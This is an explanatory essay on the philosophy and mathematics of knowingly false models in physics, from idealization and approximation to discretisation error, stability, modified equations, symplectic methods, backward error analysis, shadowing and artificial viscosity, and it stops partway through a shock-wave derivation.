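# Models known to be false but useful: discretised equations and neural-network surrogates in physics

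## What does it mean to rely on a model one knows to be false?

A scientific model is something people study in place of the thing they want to know about. It can be a wooden car in a wind tunnel, an imagined pendulum with a weightless string, a set of equations or a computer program. Philosophers call the part of the world that a model stands in for its *target system*, the term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*. In physics, a model usually begins with a *governing equation*, the equation that physical theory supplies for the target system. For flowing air and water, these are the Navier–Stokes equations, which relate a fluid's velocity, pressure and density at each point to how they change over time.

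Many of the calculations that physicists and engineers trust most use models that they know to be false. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes. Astronomers treat a planet's whole mass as if it were at a single point. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks (programs that adjust a large set of internal numbers until their output matches given examples) to imitate calculations that take too long to repeat. These people could list much of what is wrong with their models, so they are not mistaken in the ordinary sense. We need to explain why the answers are so often good anyway, and how anyone can tell beforehand when they will not be.

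A model is false if, read as a literal description of its target system, it includes something untrue. A model that only leaves things out is incomplete, but everything in it may still be accurate. For example, a model of the planets can omit their colours without misdescribing them, whereas one that treats them as perfect spheres distorts their shape. Philosophers call the omission an Aristotelian idealization and the distortion a Galilean one. The two are hard to separate in calculation. A formula for a falling body may leave out air resistance, but using it to compute the body's speed in effect sets the resistance to zero.

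A model known to be false also differs from a theory that turned out to be mistaken. Scientists of the late eighteenth century who explained heat by a fluid called caloric thought that the fluid existed. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, whose *The Philosophy of As-If* appeared in 1911, built a philosophical system on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, someone who puts forward a hypothesis holds that it may be true and hopes that experience will settle the matter, whereas someone who uses a fiction treats a thing as something they know it is not. Vaihinger's examples of fictions include treating the sun and the earth as points to compute their attraction.

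On this account the label depends on the user's attitude, so the same equations can be a hypothesis for one user and a fiction for another. Vaihinger thought that fictions regularly became hypotheses and that hypotheses regularly survived as fictions. Newton's mechanics survived in this way. Physicists long took it for the truth about motion, and engineers went on using it after relativity superseded it. They can do so safely because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* notes, certain relativistic equations turn into the classical ones as speeds approach zero. The practical advantage of knowing where a model is false is that the user can ask how much the false part will affect the answer, which a believer in caloric had no reason to do.

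### From molecules to a neural network

Modern calculations tend to contain several layers of falsehood. Air flowing over a wing is mostly empty space between molecules, but the Navier–Stokes equations describe it as a fluid that fills space, with a density and a velocity at every point. This first falsehood does little harm for a wing. A cube of ordinary air a thousandth of a millimetre wide holds roughly 25 million molecules, and chance makes that number vary by only about one part in 5,000, so the density there has a steady value. A cube a hundred times narrower holds about 25 molecules, and the number varies by a fifth, so a continuous fluid describes the air poorly at that scale.

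Nobody can solve the continuum equation exactly for the air around a real wing. Programmers therefore replace it with arithmetic on finitely many points and time steps, which is called *discretisation*. The program that does the arithmetic is a *solver*. In the resulting model, the air has values only at the grid points, and time moves in jumps. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) lists four ways in which a solver can depart from its equation: the spacing of the points, the length of the time step, replacing curved relationships with straight-line ones, and stopping a repeated calculation before it has settled. Users can shrink all of these errors by using more computation. Some modellers also deliberately falsify the grid equations by adding terms that correspond to nothing in the fluid, because this improves the results.

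Even a good solver may be too slow for an engineer who needs thousands of runs, each with a slightly different wing shape, to find the best one. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the same Koehler, describes the usual remedy. Researchers choose a numerical method, a grid and a time step, run the resulting solver from many starting states, and record the states it produces. They then train a network to predict each recorded state from the one before. To make a forecast, they repeatedly feed the network its own output. Such a network is called a *surrogate* or emulator, a fast model trained to reproduce a slow calculation.

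The false assumption behind a surrogate is harder to state than the earlier ones, "air is continuous" and "air exists only at grid points", which are plainly untrue. The user assumes that a rule fitted to recorded examples will match the solver's rule elsewhere, including on states the solver never computed, and this holds only roughly. In a related comparison of ways to reduce the computation a simulation needs, Köhler says that researchers who simplify the physics or stop the numerical work early keep control over numerical guarantees and first principles, while those who fit a model to examples often loosen that control on purpose.

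The error of each model in this chain is measured against the model before it. A solver's error is its distance from the governing equation, and a solver with no error would still treat air as continuous. A surrogate's error is usually measured as its distance from the solver, so a perfect surrogate would copy the solver's faults. A later model is not necessarily a worse description of the physical system than an earlier one, because an error at one link can partly cancel an error at another.

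Koehler and Thuerey found cases in which a network is more accurate than the solver it was trained on. They trained networks only on the output of a coarse solver, then measured both against a more accurate reference. In some conditions the ratio of the network's average error to the solver's fell below 1, which one would not expect. The simplest case concerns a substance carried along by a steady current. They fitted a rule with two adjustable numbers to the solver's output for waves of a single length, and the rule was then more accurate than the solver for a range of shorter waves. The solver's errors vary with wavelength in a regular pattern and the rule's in a different one, and over that range the rule's errors happen to be smaller. They proved such results for three simple linear equations and observed the effect in larger networks on two test problems, though they do not expect it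 everywhere. The reference is also a better solution of the equation, not a measurement of a fluid, so the comparison does not test how well the network matches a real fluid.

### Inexact descriptions and substitute systems

Someone who says "air is continuous", knowing that it isn't, may be describing air inexactly or describing an imaginary fluid that resembles air. The philosopher of physics John Norton draws this distinction in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target system. An *idealization* is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. Only an idealization introduces a new system to talk about. Which properties matter depends on the use. For example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if we want to know how blocks stack, but not if we want to know whether they float.

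Norton's first example is a body that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. If the drag on a body of unit mass is proportional to its speed v, the governing equation is

dv/dt = g − kv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the drag. The solution, written out as a series, is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Keeping only the first term gives v = gt. As a rough statement about this body in this medium, the formula is an approximation. With the same arithmetic, it also exactly describes an imaginary body falling in a vacuum, which is an idealization of the real one.

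Let g be 9.81 metres per second squared and k be 0.01 per second, so that drag takes away speed at a rate of 1% per second. The two formulas then give these speeds:

| Time since release | Vacuum formula | Drag formula | Vacuum formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 19.6 m/s | 19.4 m/s | 1% |
| 20 s | 196 m/s | 178 m/s | 10% |
| 200 s | 1,962 m/s | 848 m/s | 131% |

The vacuum formula is false in the same way in every row because it ignores the medium. It would be accurate enough for almost anyone during the first few seconds, but it is useless after 200 seconds. The first term dropped from the series, gkt²/2, is kt/2 times as large as the term kept. That ratio is one hundredth at 2 seconds and one at 200 seconds. Whether the formula is accurate enough therefore depends on kt and on the relative error the user can tolerate. In a medium with a tenth of the drag, the formula would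 stay within the same relative error for ten times as long.

The drag formula is also an approximation. It implies that the body has fallen about 111 kilometres after 200 seconds. A body that fell that far to the ground would have started above nearly all the air, so k could not have stayed constant. At such speeds, air resistance is also closer to being proportional to the square of the speed. The 848 metres per second therefore comes from a better model, and the 131% is an error relative to that model.

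Norton's distinction between idealization and approximation doesn't change the numbers that v = gt gives, but it begins to matter when a model rests on a limit, such as infinitely many molecules. A user can always turn an idealization into an approximation by keeping the description and dropping the imaginary system, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, a bacterial colony grows according to the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), which is inexact because bacteria come in whole numbers, and which becomes more accurate as the colony grows. However, a colony of infinitely many bacteria is not an ideal case of the law, because the equation would then reduce to infinity equals infinity.

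Sometimes the limiting system exists, but its properties differ from the limits of the finite systems' properties. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape approaches an infinite cylinder of radius 1, for which the ratio is 2. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give an error of about 15%, and further stretching would not remove it. Norton finds the same problem in physics, where a finite row of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite row can violate that law by starting to move spontaneously. The safe course in such cases is to use the limiting values without believing in, or even imagining, an infinite system that has them.

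The continuous fluid of the Navier–Stokes equations is easy to picture as a substance in its own right, and physicists often talk about it that way. A trained network, by contrast, can serve purely as an approximation. Its numbers lie close to a solver's, and its user doesn't need to imagine a fluid that behaves exactly as the network computes.

### "All models are wrong"

Discussions of false models usually quote the statistician George Box's remark that "All models are wrong, but some are useful." Rick Wicklin, a statistician at the software company SAS, traced its history in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025). The first half appears in Box's 1976 article "Science and Statistics", where Box drew two pieces of advice from it. Scientists should look for an economical description, since they cannot reach a correct one by "excessive elaboration", and they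 "must be alert to what is importantly wrong". Box noted that nature has never contained a normal distribution or a straight line, though statisticians who assume them often get results that match the world closely enough. The full sentence was a section heading in a 1978 conference paper, published in 1979. Box used it again in a 1987 textbook written with Norman Draper, in a passage on using polynomials to approximate an unknown curve. According to the quotation collection WIST, the same book also has a less famous version, in which the practical question about models is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful".

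The less famous version is the better guide because it concerns the amount of error. The aphorism gives no way to choose between models. If every model is wrong, being wrong does not distinguish good models from bad ones, and "some are useful" does not identify which ones, or for what. The aphorism applies equally well to the vacuum formula at 2 seconds and at 200. To choose a model, a user needs to know the size of the error in the quantity that matters and how much error the job allows. This is the idea behind the standard of adequacy for purpose.

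Statisticians have recently criticised the remark on two grounds. According to *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026), people often use it to excuse a model's poor fit because the model gives insight. But a poor fit can destroy the guarantees that made the insight worth having, such as a known rate of false positives. The paper also objects to sorting models into right and wrong, since a straight-line model may serve well for most observations in a sample and badly for the rest. Similarly, the model of the falling body works well for some seconds of the fall and badly for others.

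*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) goes further and reverses the saying, arguing that most models are correct and are useful for that reason. The argument borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret people's words only if most of what they believe is true. On this view, a model in serious use has already been tested against data and criticised by other analysts, and this has made it largely true. That fairly describes the vacuum formula's predictions over the first two seconds, but not the assumption that there is no medium, which remains false however often the formula is used successfully. A model's output can be nearly right while one of its premises is plainly wrong, and calling the model "mostly correct" obscures that difference.

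Philosophers have long disagreed about how strongly a model's success supports its premises. *Scientific realism* is the view that a theory's success is evidence that it is at least approximately true, including its claims about things too small to see. The best-known argument for this view is that the accuracy of our best theories would otherwise be a miracle. *Instrumentalism* is the view that theories and models are tools, and that what matters is how reliable they are in practice. Fine (1998) points out in *Fictionalism* that a theory can be reliable without being true and without the things it mentions existing.

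## How can a step-by-step calculation give right answers about a continuous equation?

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes at each instant. The simplest way to turn one into arithmetic is a method that the mathematician Leonhard Euler published in the eighteenth century. The user works out the rate now, pretends that it will stay constant for a short time h, moves the quantity forward accordingly, and then works out the new rate. For an equation y′ = f(y), one step is

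y(t + h) ≈ y(t) + h f(y(t)).

The equation y′ = −y with y(0) = 1 describes a radioactive sample that decays at a rate proportional to what is left. Its exact solution is e^(−t), which equals 0.3679 at t = 1. Euler's method multiplies y by 1 − h at each step of length h. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.3487, and twenty steps of 0.05 give 0.95²⁰ = 0.3585. Both answers are too low because the real decay slows down during each step, while Euler's method uses the starting rate for the whole step. The errors are 0.0192 and 0.0094, so halving the step roughly halves the error.

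The exact solution, written as a series, explains this:

y(t + h) = y(t) + h y′(t) + (h²/2) y″(t) + …

Euler's method keeps the first two terms of the Taylor series, so each step introduces an error of about (h²/2)y″. Reaching t = 1 takes 1/h steps, and the errors add up to a total proportional to h. The *truncation error* is the error in one step divided by h, which here is about hy″/2. It is the difference between the continuous equation and its discrete replacement. A method has *order* p if its truncation error shrinks in proportion to h^p, so Euler's method has order 1. With a method of order 4, halving the step would cut the error about sixteenfold.

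An error this regular is easy to reduce. If a step of 0.1 leaves twice the error of a step of 0.05, the gap between the two answers is about as large as the error in the better one. Adding the gap to the better answer gives 2 × 0.3585 − 0.3487 = 0.3683, which is wrong by only 0.0004. This method, called *Richardson extrapolation* after the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, combines two answers with errors of 5% and 3% into one with an error of about 0.1%, without using the true value. The gap also estimates the error, which is why engineers report results from several grids.

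The pattern holds only when the steps are small enough. With a step of 2.1, Euler's method multiplies y by −1.1 each time, so the computed amount of material goes 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33. After fifty steps it is about 117, though almost none of the real sample would remain. For any step above 2, the computed amount grows in magnitude without limit.

### Consistency, stability and convergence

*Convergence* means that the computed answer approaches the true solution as the steps shrink. It requires more than a small truncation error, because later steps can magnify earlier errors. Mathematicians therefore check truncation error and magnification separately. A scheme is *consistent* if its truncation error goes to zero with the step size, so that it approximates the right equation. It is *stable* if the most it can magnify a small error stays below one fixed limit for all sufficiently fine grids.

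According to the *Lax–Richtmyer equivalence theorem* of 1956, a consistent scheme for a linear, well-posed problem converges if and only if it is stable. A problem is linear if the sum of the solutions for two sets of data is the solution for the summed data. It is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution depends continuously on the data.

The half of the theorem that users rely on has a short proof. Write the discrete equations as Au = f, where u lists the computed values at all the grid points. The true solution's values at those points, v, satisfy the same equations except for a small truncation error τ, so Av = f + τ. Subtracting gives A(v − u) = τ. If the inverse of A magnifies nothing by more than a fixed factor K, the error v − u is at most K times the truncation error, so it goes to zero as the truncation error does. Tekriwal, Duraisamy and Jeannin verified this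 half in *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) using Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

A consistent scheme can fail badly. Consider *advection*, in which a current of speed c carries a substance along without changing its profile:

∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0.

If the grid points are Δx apart and the time step is Δt, the current crosses a fraction C = cΔt/Δx of a grid cell in each step. The obvious estimate of the slope ∂u/∂x at a point uses its neighbours on both sides, which gives second-order accuracy in space. However, *Learning to simulate partially known spatio-temporal dynamics with trainable difference operators* (2023) notes that combining this estimate with Euler's method in time is unstable whatever the value of C. At C = 0.5, a ripple four cells long grows about 70,000-fold in 100 steps. If Δx and Δt are both halved, reaching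 the same time takes 200 steps, and a four-cell ripple grows about 5-billion-fold. Rounding errors contain traces of such ripples, so a finer grid makes the answer worse.

The *upwind scheme* cures this by using a cruder estimate of the slope, taken only from the neighbour that the current is coming from:

new u(x) = (1 − C) u(x) + C u(x − Δx).

If C lies between 0 and 1, each new value is a weighted average of two old ones, so it cannot exceed the largest old value. If C is greater than 1, one weight is negative and errors grow. This limit is an example of the *Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition*, published in 1928, under which a scheme can converge only if it draws on all the data that affect the true solution. In the upwind scheme, data move one cell per step, so the flow must not cross more than one cell per step. For a wind of 50 metres per second and cells 10 kilometres wide, the longest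 permissible step is 200 seconds. Halving the cell width in all three dimensions takes sixteen times as much computation, because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many steps. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for convergence, since the unstable scheme also satisfies it when C is at most 1.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Rounding usually causes less error than the finite step, but some formulas can magnify that error. *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error* (Fillion, 2023) compares two algebraically identical formulas, x(√(x+1) − √x) and x/(√(x+1) + √x). For x = 500, working to four significant figures, the first gives 10.00 and the second 11.18. The true value is 11.17. The first formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which removes most of the correct digits and leaves the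 rounding errors.

### What remains unproved for nonlinear equations

The short proof above subtracts one set of equations from another. This works only if the equations are linear, and those of fluid flow are nonlinear. Mathematicians can still prove convergence for many nonlinear problems, for example over a period in which the true solution stays smooth. They can prove much less about flows with shock waves or turbulence.

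The equations for gas flow without viscosity, also named after Euler, express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and their solutions can develop jumps. Peter Lax and Burton Wendroff proved that if a scheme conserves these quantities exactly and converges as the grid becomes finer, its limit satisfies the equations in a generalised sense that allows jumps. Their theorem does not guarantee that the scheme converges, or that there is only one such solution. In more than one dimension there can be infinitely many, even among those that obey a version of the second law of thermodynamics, according to *Convergence of finite volume schemes for the Euler equations* (2018). *Construction of approximate entropy measure valued solutions for hyperbolic systems* (2014) gives numerical evidence that even state-of-the-art schemes may not converge to any one of them.

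One response is to run the solver from many slightly different starting states and study the distribution of the results, instead of seeking a single flow. Researchers can prove that some versions of this procedure converge, but in a weaker sense. The limit may be only a set of probabilities for the values at each point, and *Statistical solutions of hyperbolic systems of conservation laws* (2019) points out that even these need not be unique. That paper uses a more demanding kind of solution, which contains much more information about the flow.

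For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, the main question was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI proved that it need not. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a three-dimensional fluid of constant density that starts at rest under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. The proof does not settle what happens when no force acts, but any general proof that a solver converges to a smooth Navier–Stokes flow must now assume that the flow stays smooth for long enough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the result has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids are not continuous at the scale of molecules.

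### Which equation does the solver solve?

Convergence concerns what happens as the step size approaches zero, but every actual calculation uses steps of a finite size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that, strictly speaking, a program that works with a discretised equation does not solve the original one. We can often find another continuous equation, called the *modified equation*, that the program solves more closely. We can then describe the error as a definite physical effect.

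For the upwind scheme, suppose that a smooth function U passes through the computed values. Replacing each term of the scheme by its series, as in the analysis of Euler's method, gives

∂U/∂t + (Δt/2) ∂²U/∂t² + … = −c ∂U/∂x + (cΔx/2) ∂²U/∂x² + …

To a first approximation U obeys the advection equation, so ∂²U/∂t² is about c² ∂²U/∂x². Substituting this and collecting terms gives the modified equation:

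∂U/∂t + c ∂U/∂x = D ∂²U/∂x², where D = (cΔx/2)(1 − C).

The term on the right describes diffusion, the spreading that blurs a drop of ink in still water. The original equation contains no diffusion, so this term comes entirely from the grid. The scheme is second-order accurate for the modified equation but only first-order accurate for the original. *A finite difference method for piecewise deterministic Markov processes* notes the same for a related problem.

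The effect can be very large. Suppose a wind of 10 metres per second carries smoke across cells 1 kilometre wide, with a time step of 50 seconds, so that C = 0.5. Then D is 2,500 square metres per second, about a hundred million times the rate at which molecules diffuse through air. After a day, a puff that began in a single cell has a standard deviation of about 21 kilometres, compared with less than 2 metres from molecular diffusion alone. In each step all the smoke should move 500 metres, but the grid has no point there. The scheme gets the average position exactly right but spreads the smoke falsely, because it moves half the smoke 1,000 metres and leaves the other half where it was.

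The formula for D also explains the scheme's behaviour in other cases. When C = 1, all the smoke moves one cell in each step, D is zero and the answer is exact. When C is greater than 1, D is negative, and diffusion in reverse sharpens every small bump without limit, causing the instability already described. If C stays fixed, halving the cell size halves D, but the width of the smear depends on the square root of D, so the puff only shrinks from 21 kilometres to 15. The blurring at a sharp edge therefore fades more slowly than the scheme's nominal order suggests. *Richardson Extrapolation for Linearly Degenerate Discontinuities* (2012) uses the modified equation in this way to explain why extrapolation still gives sensible estimates of the convergence rate at a jump.

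Knowing about the false effect helps people interpret results. *On numerical broadening of particle size spectra* (2020) applies the analysis to a model of particles that grow by condensation. The "current" carries particles towards larger sizes, and the false diffusion makes the computed range of sizes too broad. A modeller who did not know this might look for a physical cause of the extra breadth. Programmers sometimes add false diffusion on purpose and call it artificial viscosity.

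### Why the kind of error can matter more than its size

In suitable units, a weight on a frictionless spring obeys q′ = p and p′ = −q, where q is its displacement and p its momentum. Its energy, (p² + q²)/2, never changes, so the weight traces a circle on a graph of p against q. We start it at q = 1 and p = 0 and calculate its motion in time steps of h = 0.1.

Euler's original method, called *explicit* because it computes everything from old values, gives

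new q = q + hp, new p = p − hq.

Squaring and adding these shows that each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h², or 1.01. After 1,000 steps, which is about sixteen swings, the energy is about 21,000 times too large. The *symplectic Euler method* differs in one detail. It updates the momentum first and then uses the new momentum to update the displacement:

new p = p − hq, new q = q + h(new p).

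With this change, p² + q² − hpq stays exactly the same from step to step. The size of pq never exceeds (p² + q²)/2, so the energy stays between 4.8% below and 5.3% above its starting value, however many steps the user takes.

In a single step, the symplectic method is no more accurate than the explicit method. After the first step, the true displacement is 0.995, but the explicit method gives 1.000 and the symplectic method gives 0.990, so both are wrong by 0.005. The explicit method's errors always point away from the centre of the circle, so they accumulate. The symplectic method's errors point outwards on some parts of the circle and inwards on others, so they cancel over a full turn.

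A method is *symplectic* if it preserves a certain measure of area on graphs of momentum against position, as the true motion of any frictionless mechanical system does. For such a system, the energy error of a symplectic method of order p typically stays within a band proportional to h^p for extremely long times, while the error of other methods generally also grows with time, according to *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (2021). Unlike in the spring example, the conservation is usually only approximate. *Backward error analysis for matrix discretizations of 2-D Euler equations* (2026) extends the guarantee to a discretised model of fluid flow on a sphere, where it holds for so long that, in practice, accumulated rounding errors would make the energy inaccurate first.

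This is consistent with the convergence theorem. Over a fixed time t, the explicit method multiplies the spring's energy by about e^(ht), which approaches 1 as the step h shrinks. But *Backward error analysis and the qualitative behaviour of stochastic optimization algorithms* (2023) stresses that the energy grows exponentially in the long run however small the step is. The theorem applies to a fixed time and a shrinking step, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for someone who simulates planets over millions of orbits with a fixed step.

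A sufficiently accurate method can still work better than one with the right structure. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, loses only about 1.4 parts in 100 million of the spring's energy at each step of 0.1, so it would take about 3.7 million steps to lose 5%. For a few hundred swings it is clearly the better choice. Structure becomes decisive in long runs, including simulations of molecules. In those simulations, neural networks that supply the forces can also make the energy drift.

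### Exact answers to nearby problems

*Backward error analysis* generalises the idea of the modified equation. The usual measure of a computed answer's accuracy is its distance from the true answer, called the *forward error*. The *backward error* is how much the problem would have to change for the computed answer to be exactly right.

Corless and Fillion (2016), in *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods*, give a small example. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has no simple formula for its solution, and an approximate method gives 1.16. Putting 1.16 into the left-hand side gives −0.0597 instead of zero, and this leftover is called the *residual*. So 1.16 is the exact solution of x⁵ − x − 0.9403 = 0, in which the last number is about 6% smaller. If the 1 in the original equation was measured with an uncertainty of 10%, the true constant could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, and the solution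 anywhere from about 1.155 to 1.179. Since 1.16 could then be the right answer, it would not be useful to compute more digits of the solution for a constant of exactly 1.

The problem's sensitivity, or *conditioning*, determines how much forward error a given backward error produces. Here, a small change in the constant changes the solution by about an eighth as much, so a backward error of 0.06 produces a forward error of 0.007. In a badly conditioned problem, a tiny backward error can produce a huge forward error. A tiny measurement error would do the same, so the sensitivity comes from the problem rather than the solver.

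From this, Fillion and Corless (2014) argue in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error* that computational error can be interpreted entirely as modelling error. A physicist who writes down a governing equation has already left out many small influences. If the solver's answer exactly satisfies an equation that differs from the original by less than those omissions, the physicist has no grounds for preferring the original equation's solution. Fillion distinguishes whether an answer is closer to the truth than another from whether it is accurate enough. Whether it is accurate enough depends on what the user knows. If we know a quantity only as 1.0 × 10⁸, then after adding 3 we should still report 1.0 × 10⁸, because 100,000,003 contains digits that nobody has measured.

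This is a strong argument for tolerating discretisation, and users can often check whether it applies. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, recommends joining the computed points with a smooth curve, substituting that curve into the governing equation and comparing the residual with the effects the modeller neglected. This check usually takes little computation and doesn't require the true solution.

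The argument has limits, however. Some computed answers do not solve any nearby problem of the same form exactly. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the example of a table of products formed from two lists of numbers. After rounding, there may be no two lists that produce the computed table exactly. The size of the backward error can also be misleading. For the spring, the explicit Euler method closely follows the modified equations

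q′ = p + (h/2)q, p′ = −q + (h/2)p.

With h = 0.1, the added terms are only a twentieth as large as the originals, but they act as negative friction and add energy to the spring for ever. No passive spring does this, so a physicist who had neglected air resistance could not treat the error as another small omission. The symplectic method solves the equation of a slightly altered spring that is still frictionless. Corless notes that many of the influences astronomers neglect, such as the pull of other planets, also conserve energy, so a symplectic method's errors resemble omissions that astronomers already accept. "Nearby" must therefore mean close in the respects that affect the quantity of interest.

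Corless also considers equations that physicists know very precisely. General relativity agrees with some measurements to about eleven significant figures, so changing the equation in the sixth figure would be hard to justify by uncertainty about the law. Even then, the user may be unsure of the starting positions, and may ask whether the computed answer is exactly right for slightly different ones.

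### When the trajectories are wrong

This last question matters most for *chaotic* systems, in which small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the motion. Corless solved the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with three variables, up to time 50 with two error tolerances, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. The three variables ended at 2.04, 3.74 and 9.95 in the first run and at −3.41, −5.38 and 17.82 in the second. Yet plots of the two complete runs look the same, with the familiar two loops shaped like a butterfly's wings.

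More precision helps very little, because small differences in the Lorenz system grow on average like e^(0.9t). An error of 10⁻⁸ becomes as large as 1 after about 20 time units, and making it ten times smaller delays this by only about 2.5 units. The backward errors are modest, though. The largest residuals in the two runs were about 0.00016 and 0.00002, so each run is an exact solution of a slightly disturbed Lorenz system.

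A computed trajectory is *shadowed* if it stays close to an exact trajectory of the original system that starts from a slightly different point. If shadowing lasts indefinitely, long-run averages along the computed trajectory are close to averages along a true one. Mathematicians have proved that shadowing does last indefinitely in *uniformly hyperbolic* systems, where the directions in which small differences grow stay clearly separate everywhere from those in which they shrink. But most chaotic systems of physical interest are not of this kind, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020). *The Relation between Approximation in Distribution and Shadowing in Molecular Dynamics* (2008) reports that researchers have demonstrated shadowing numerically in more realistic systems over long but finite times.

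Even perfect shadowing would not guarantee the right statistics, because the exact trajectory being shadowed might be very unusual. One example is the rule "double the number and drop any whole part", applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. From almost every starting point, the results spread evenly over the interval, with an average of one half. A computer that stores numbers in binary applies this rule without rounding error, so its trajectory is exact. But each doubling removes a binary digit, so a number stored with 53 digits after the point reaches 0 after at most 53 steps and stays there.

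Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020) found the same problem in a less artificial form in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*. They slightly altered a simple chaotic rule and proved that the shadowing trajectories can almost always be untypical. They also compared repeating solutions of the Lorenz equations with typical ones. The average of the third variable hardly differed: it was 23.05 for one repeating solution and 23.67 for typical solutions. But the average of another quantity, which depends almost entirely on rare low values of that variable, was about 10⁻³⁵ for the repeating solution and 10⁻⁵ for typical ones. They warn that simulations of turbulence may also give wrong long-term averages, although their proofs concern much simpler systems.

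According to Corless, the statistics usually come out right because many of them are insensitive to small, persistent disturbances, even though the trajectories are not. In the Lorenz system, a disturbed trajectory still returns to the same butterfly-shaped region. The disturbance changes when the trajectory visits each part of the region but has little effect on how often. Corless argues that any useful model must have robust statistics of this kind, since no real apparatus is free from disturbances such as passing trucks. This argument is a good reason to expect robust statistics from a model that has already matched a real system, but it isn't a proof, and Corless calls the full explanation an open problem. Simulations of molecules also lack a full explanation, since backward error analysis alone cannot account for the accuracy that researchers observe, according to *A Conjecture about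 Molecular Dynamics*.

Corless advises users to repeat a calculation with different tolerances and check that the statistics agree, and to monitor any quantity that should stay constant. In one test, Corless applied a symplectic method with a fixed step to a simplified model of a star's motion in a galaxy. The motion was regular with a step of 1.175, looked chaotic at about 1.234, and was regular again at about 1.266. The chaos came entirely from the step size, and it could be detected from the energy, which was nearly constant at 1.175 but varied by as much as twice its starting value at 1.234.

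## Can adding a false term make a simulation more accurate?

Programmers add *artificial viscosity*, a friction far stronger than any real gas has, so that a simulation can handle shock waves. They add it on purpose, whereas the false chaos in Corless's galaxy was an accident of the step size.

A shock is a thin layer in which a moving gas abruptly becomes denser and hotter. Explosions and supersonic aircraft both produce shocks. The layer is a few *mean free paths* thick, a mean free path being the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In ordinary air, the layer is about a quarter of a micrometre thick. Fitting five grid cells across it would require cells a twentieth of a micrometre wide, and a cubic metre of air would contain 8 × 10²¹ of them, far more than any computer can handle. On any practical grid, the whole shock fits between two neighbouring grid points, so the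 computed values jump from one point to the next.

Accurate schemes handle jumps badly. Take the advection equation again, with the current crossing half a cell per step. A standard scheme that is second-order accurate in both space and time, the Lax–Wendroff method, then uses the rule

new u(x) = 0.375 u(x − Δx) + 0.75 u(x) − 0.125 u(x + Δx).

If u is 1 behind a front and 0 ahead of it, the new value in the last cell behind the front is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125, although nothing in the data exceeds 1. Later steps turn this overshoot into a train of ripples. In a simulated gas, density and pressure oscillate behind the shock. A real shock turns some of the gas's kinetic energy into heat, but a scheme with no friction cannot do this, so the energy stays in the cells as these oscillations.

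The upwind scheme produces no ripples, but it blurs the solution. Sergei Godunov proved in his 1954 doctoral thesis that any scheme that uses the same weights at every grid point and never creates new peaks or troughs is at most first-order accurate.

### A viscosity thousands of times too large

Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning (2022), in *Artificial Viscosity*, trace the remedy to a letter that the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote to John von Neumann in March 1944, before the first electronic computer was running. Viscosity and heat conduction give a real shock its small width. Peierls suggested widening the shock by "assuming a viscosity very much larger than the actual". William Rankine had already shown in 1870 that a shock's speed, and the changes in the gas across it, do not depend on the viscosity.

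Robert Richtmyer turned the suggestion into a method in a Los Alamos report of March 1948. A second report followed that August, with a test calculation of fewer than twenty time steps that Irene Stegun seems to have done by hand. Both reports were secret, so the method became known through an article that von Neumann and Richtmyer published in 1950, which contains only part of what Richtmyer had worked out. In modern notation, the program adds to the pressure a quantity

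q = ρ c Δx² (du/dx)²,

where ρ is the density, u the velocity, Δx the width of a cell and c a number that the user chooses, usually about 2. The product of Δx and du/dx is roughly the change in velocity from one cell to the next, so q is about twice the density times the square of that change. Where the flow is smooth, neighbouring cells move at almost the same speed and q is tiny. Halving the cell width there cuts it to a quarter. In a shock, the velocity changes by a large amount over a few cells however narrow they are, so q stays large.

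Real viscous stress is proportional to du/dx rather than to its square, and its strength depends on the gas rather than on the grid. If cells are a millimetre wide and the velocity changes by 100 metres per second from one to the next, q acts like a viscosity of about 0.2 square metres per second, which is about 13,000 times that of air.

Richtmyer chose the square so that weak and strong shocks would cover about the same number of cells. For a steady shock in an ideal gas, with real viscosity neglected, the conservation of mass, momentum and energy gives

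c Δx² (du/dx)² = ((γ + 1)/2)(u₀ − u)(u − u₁).

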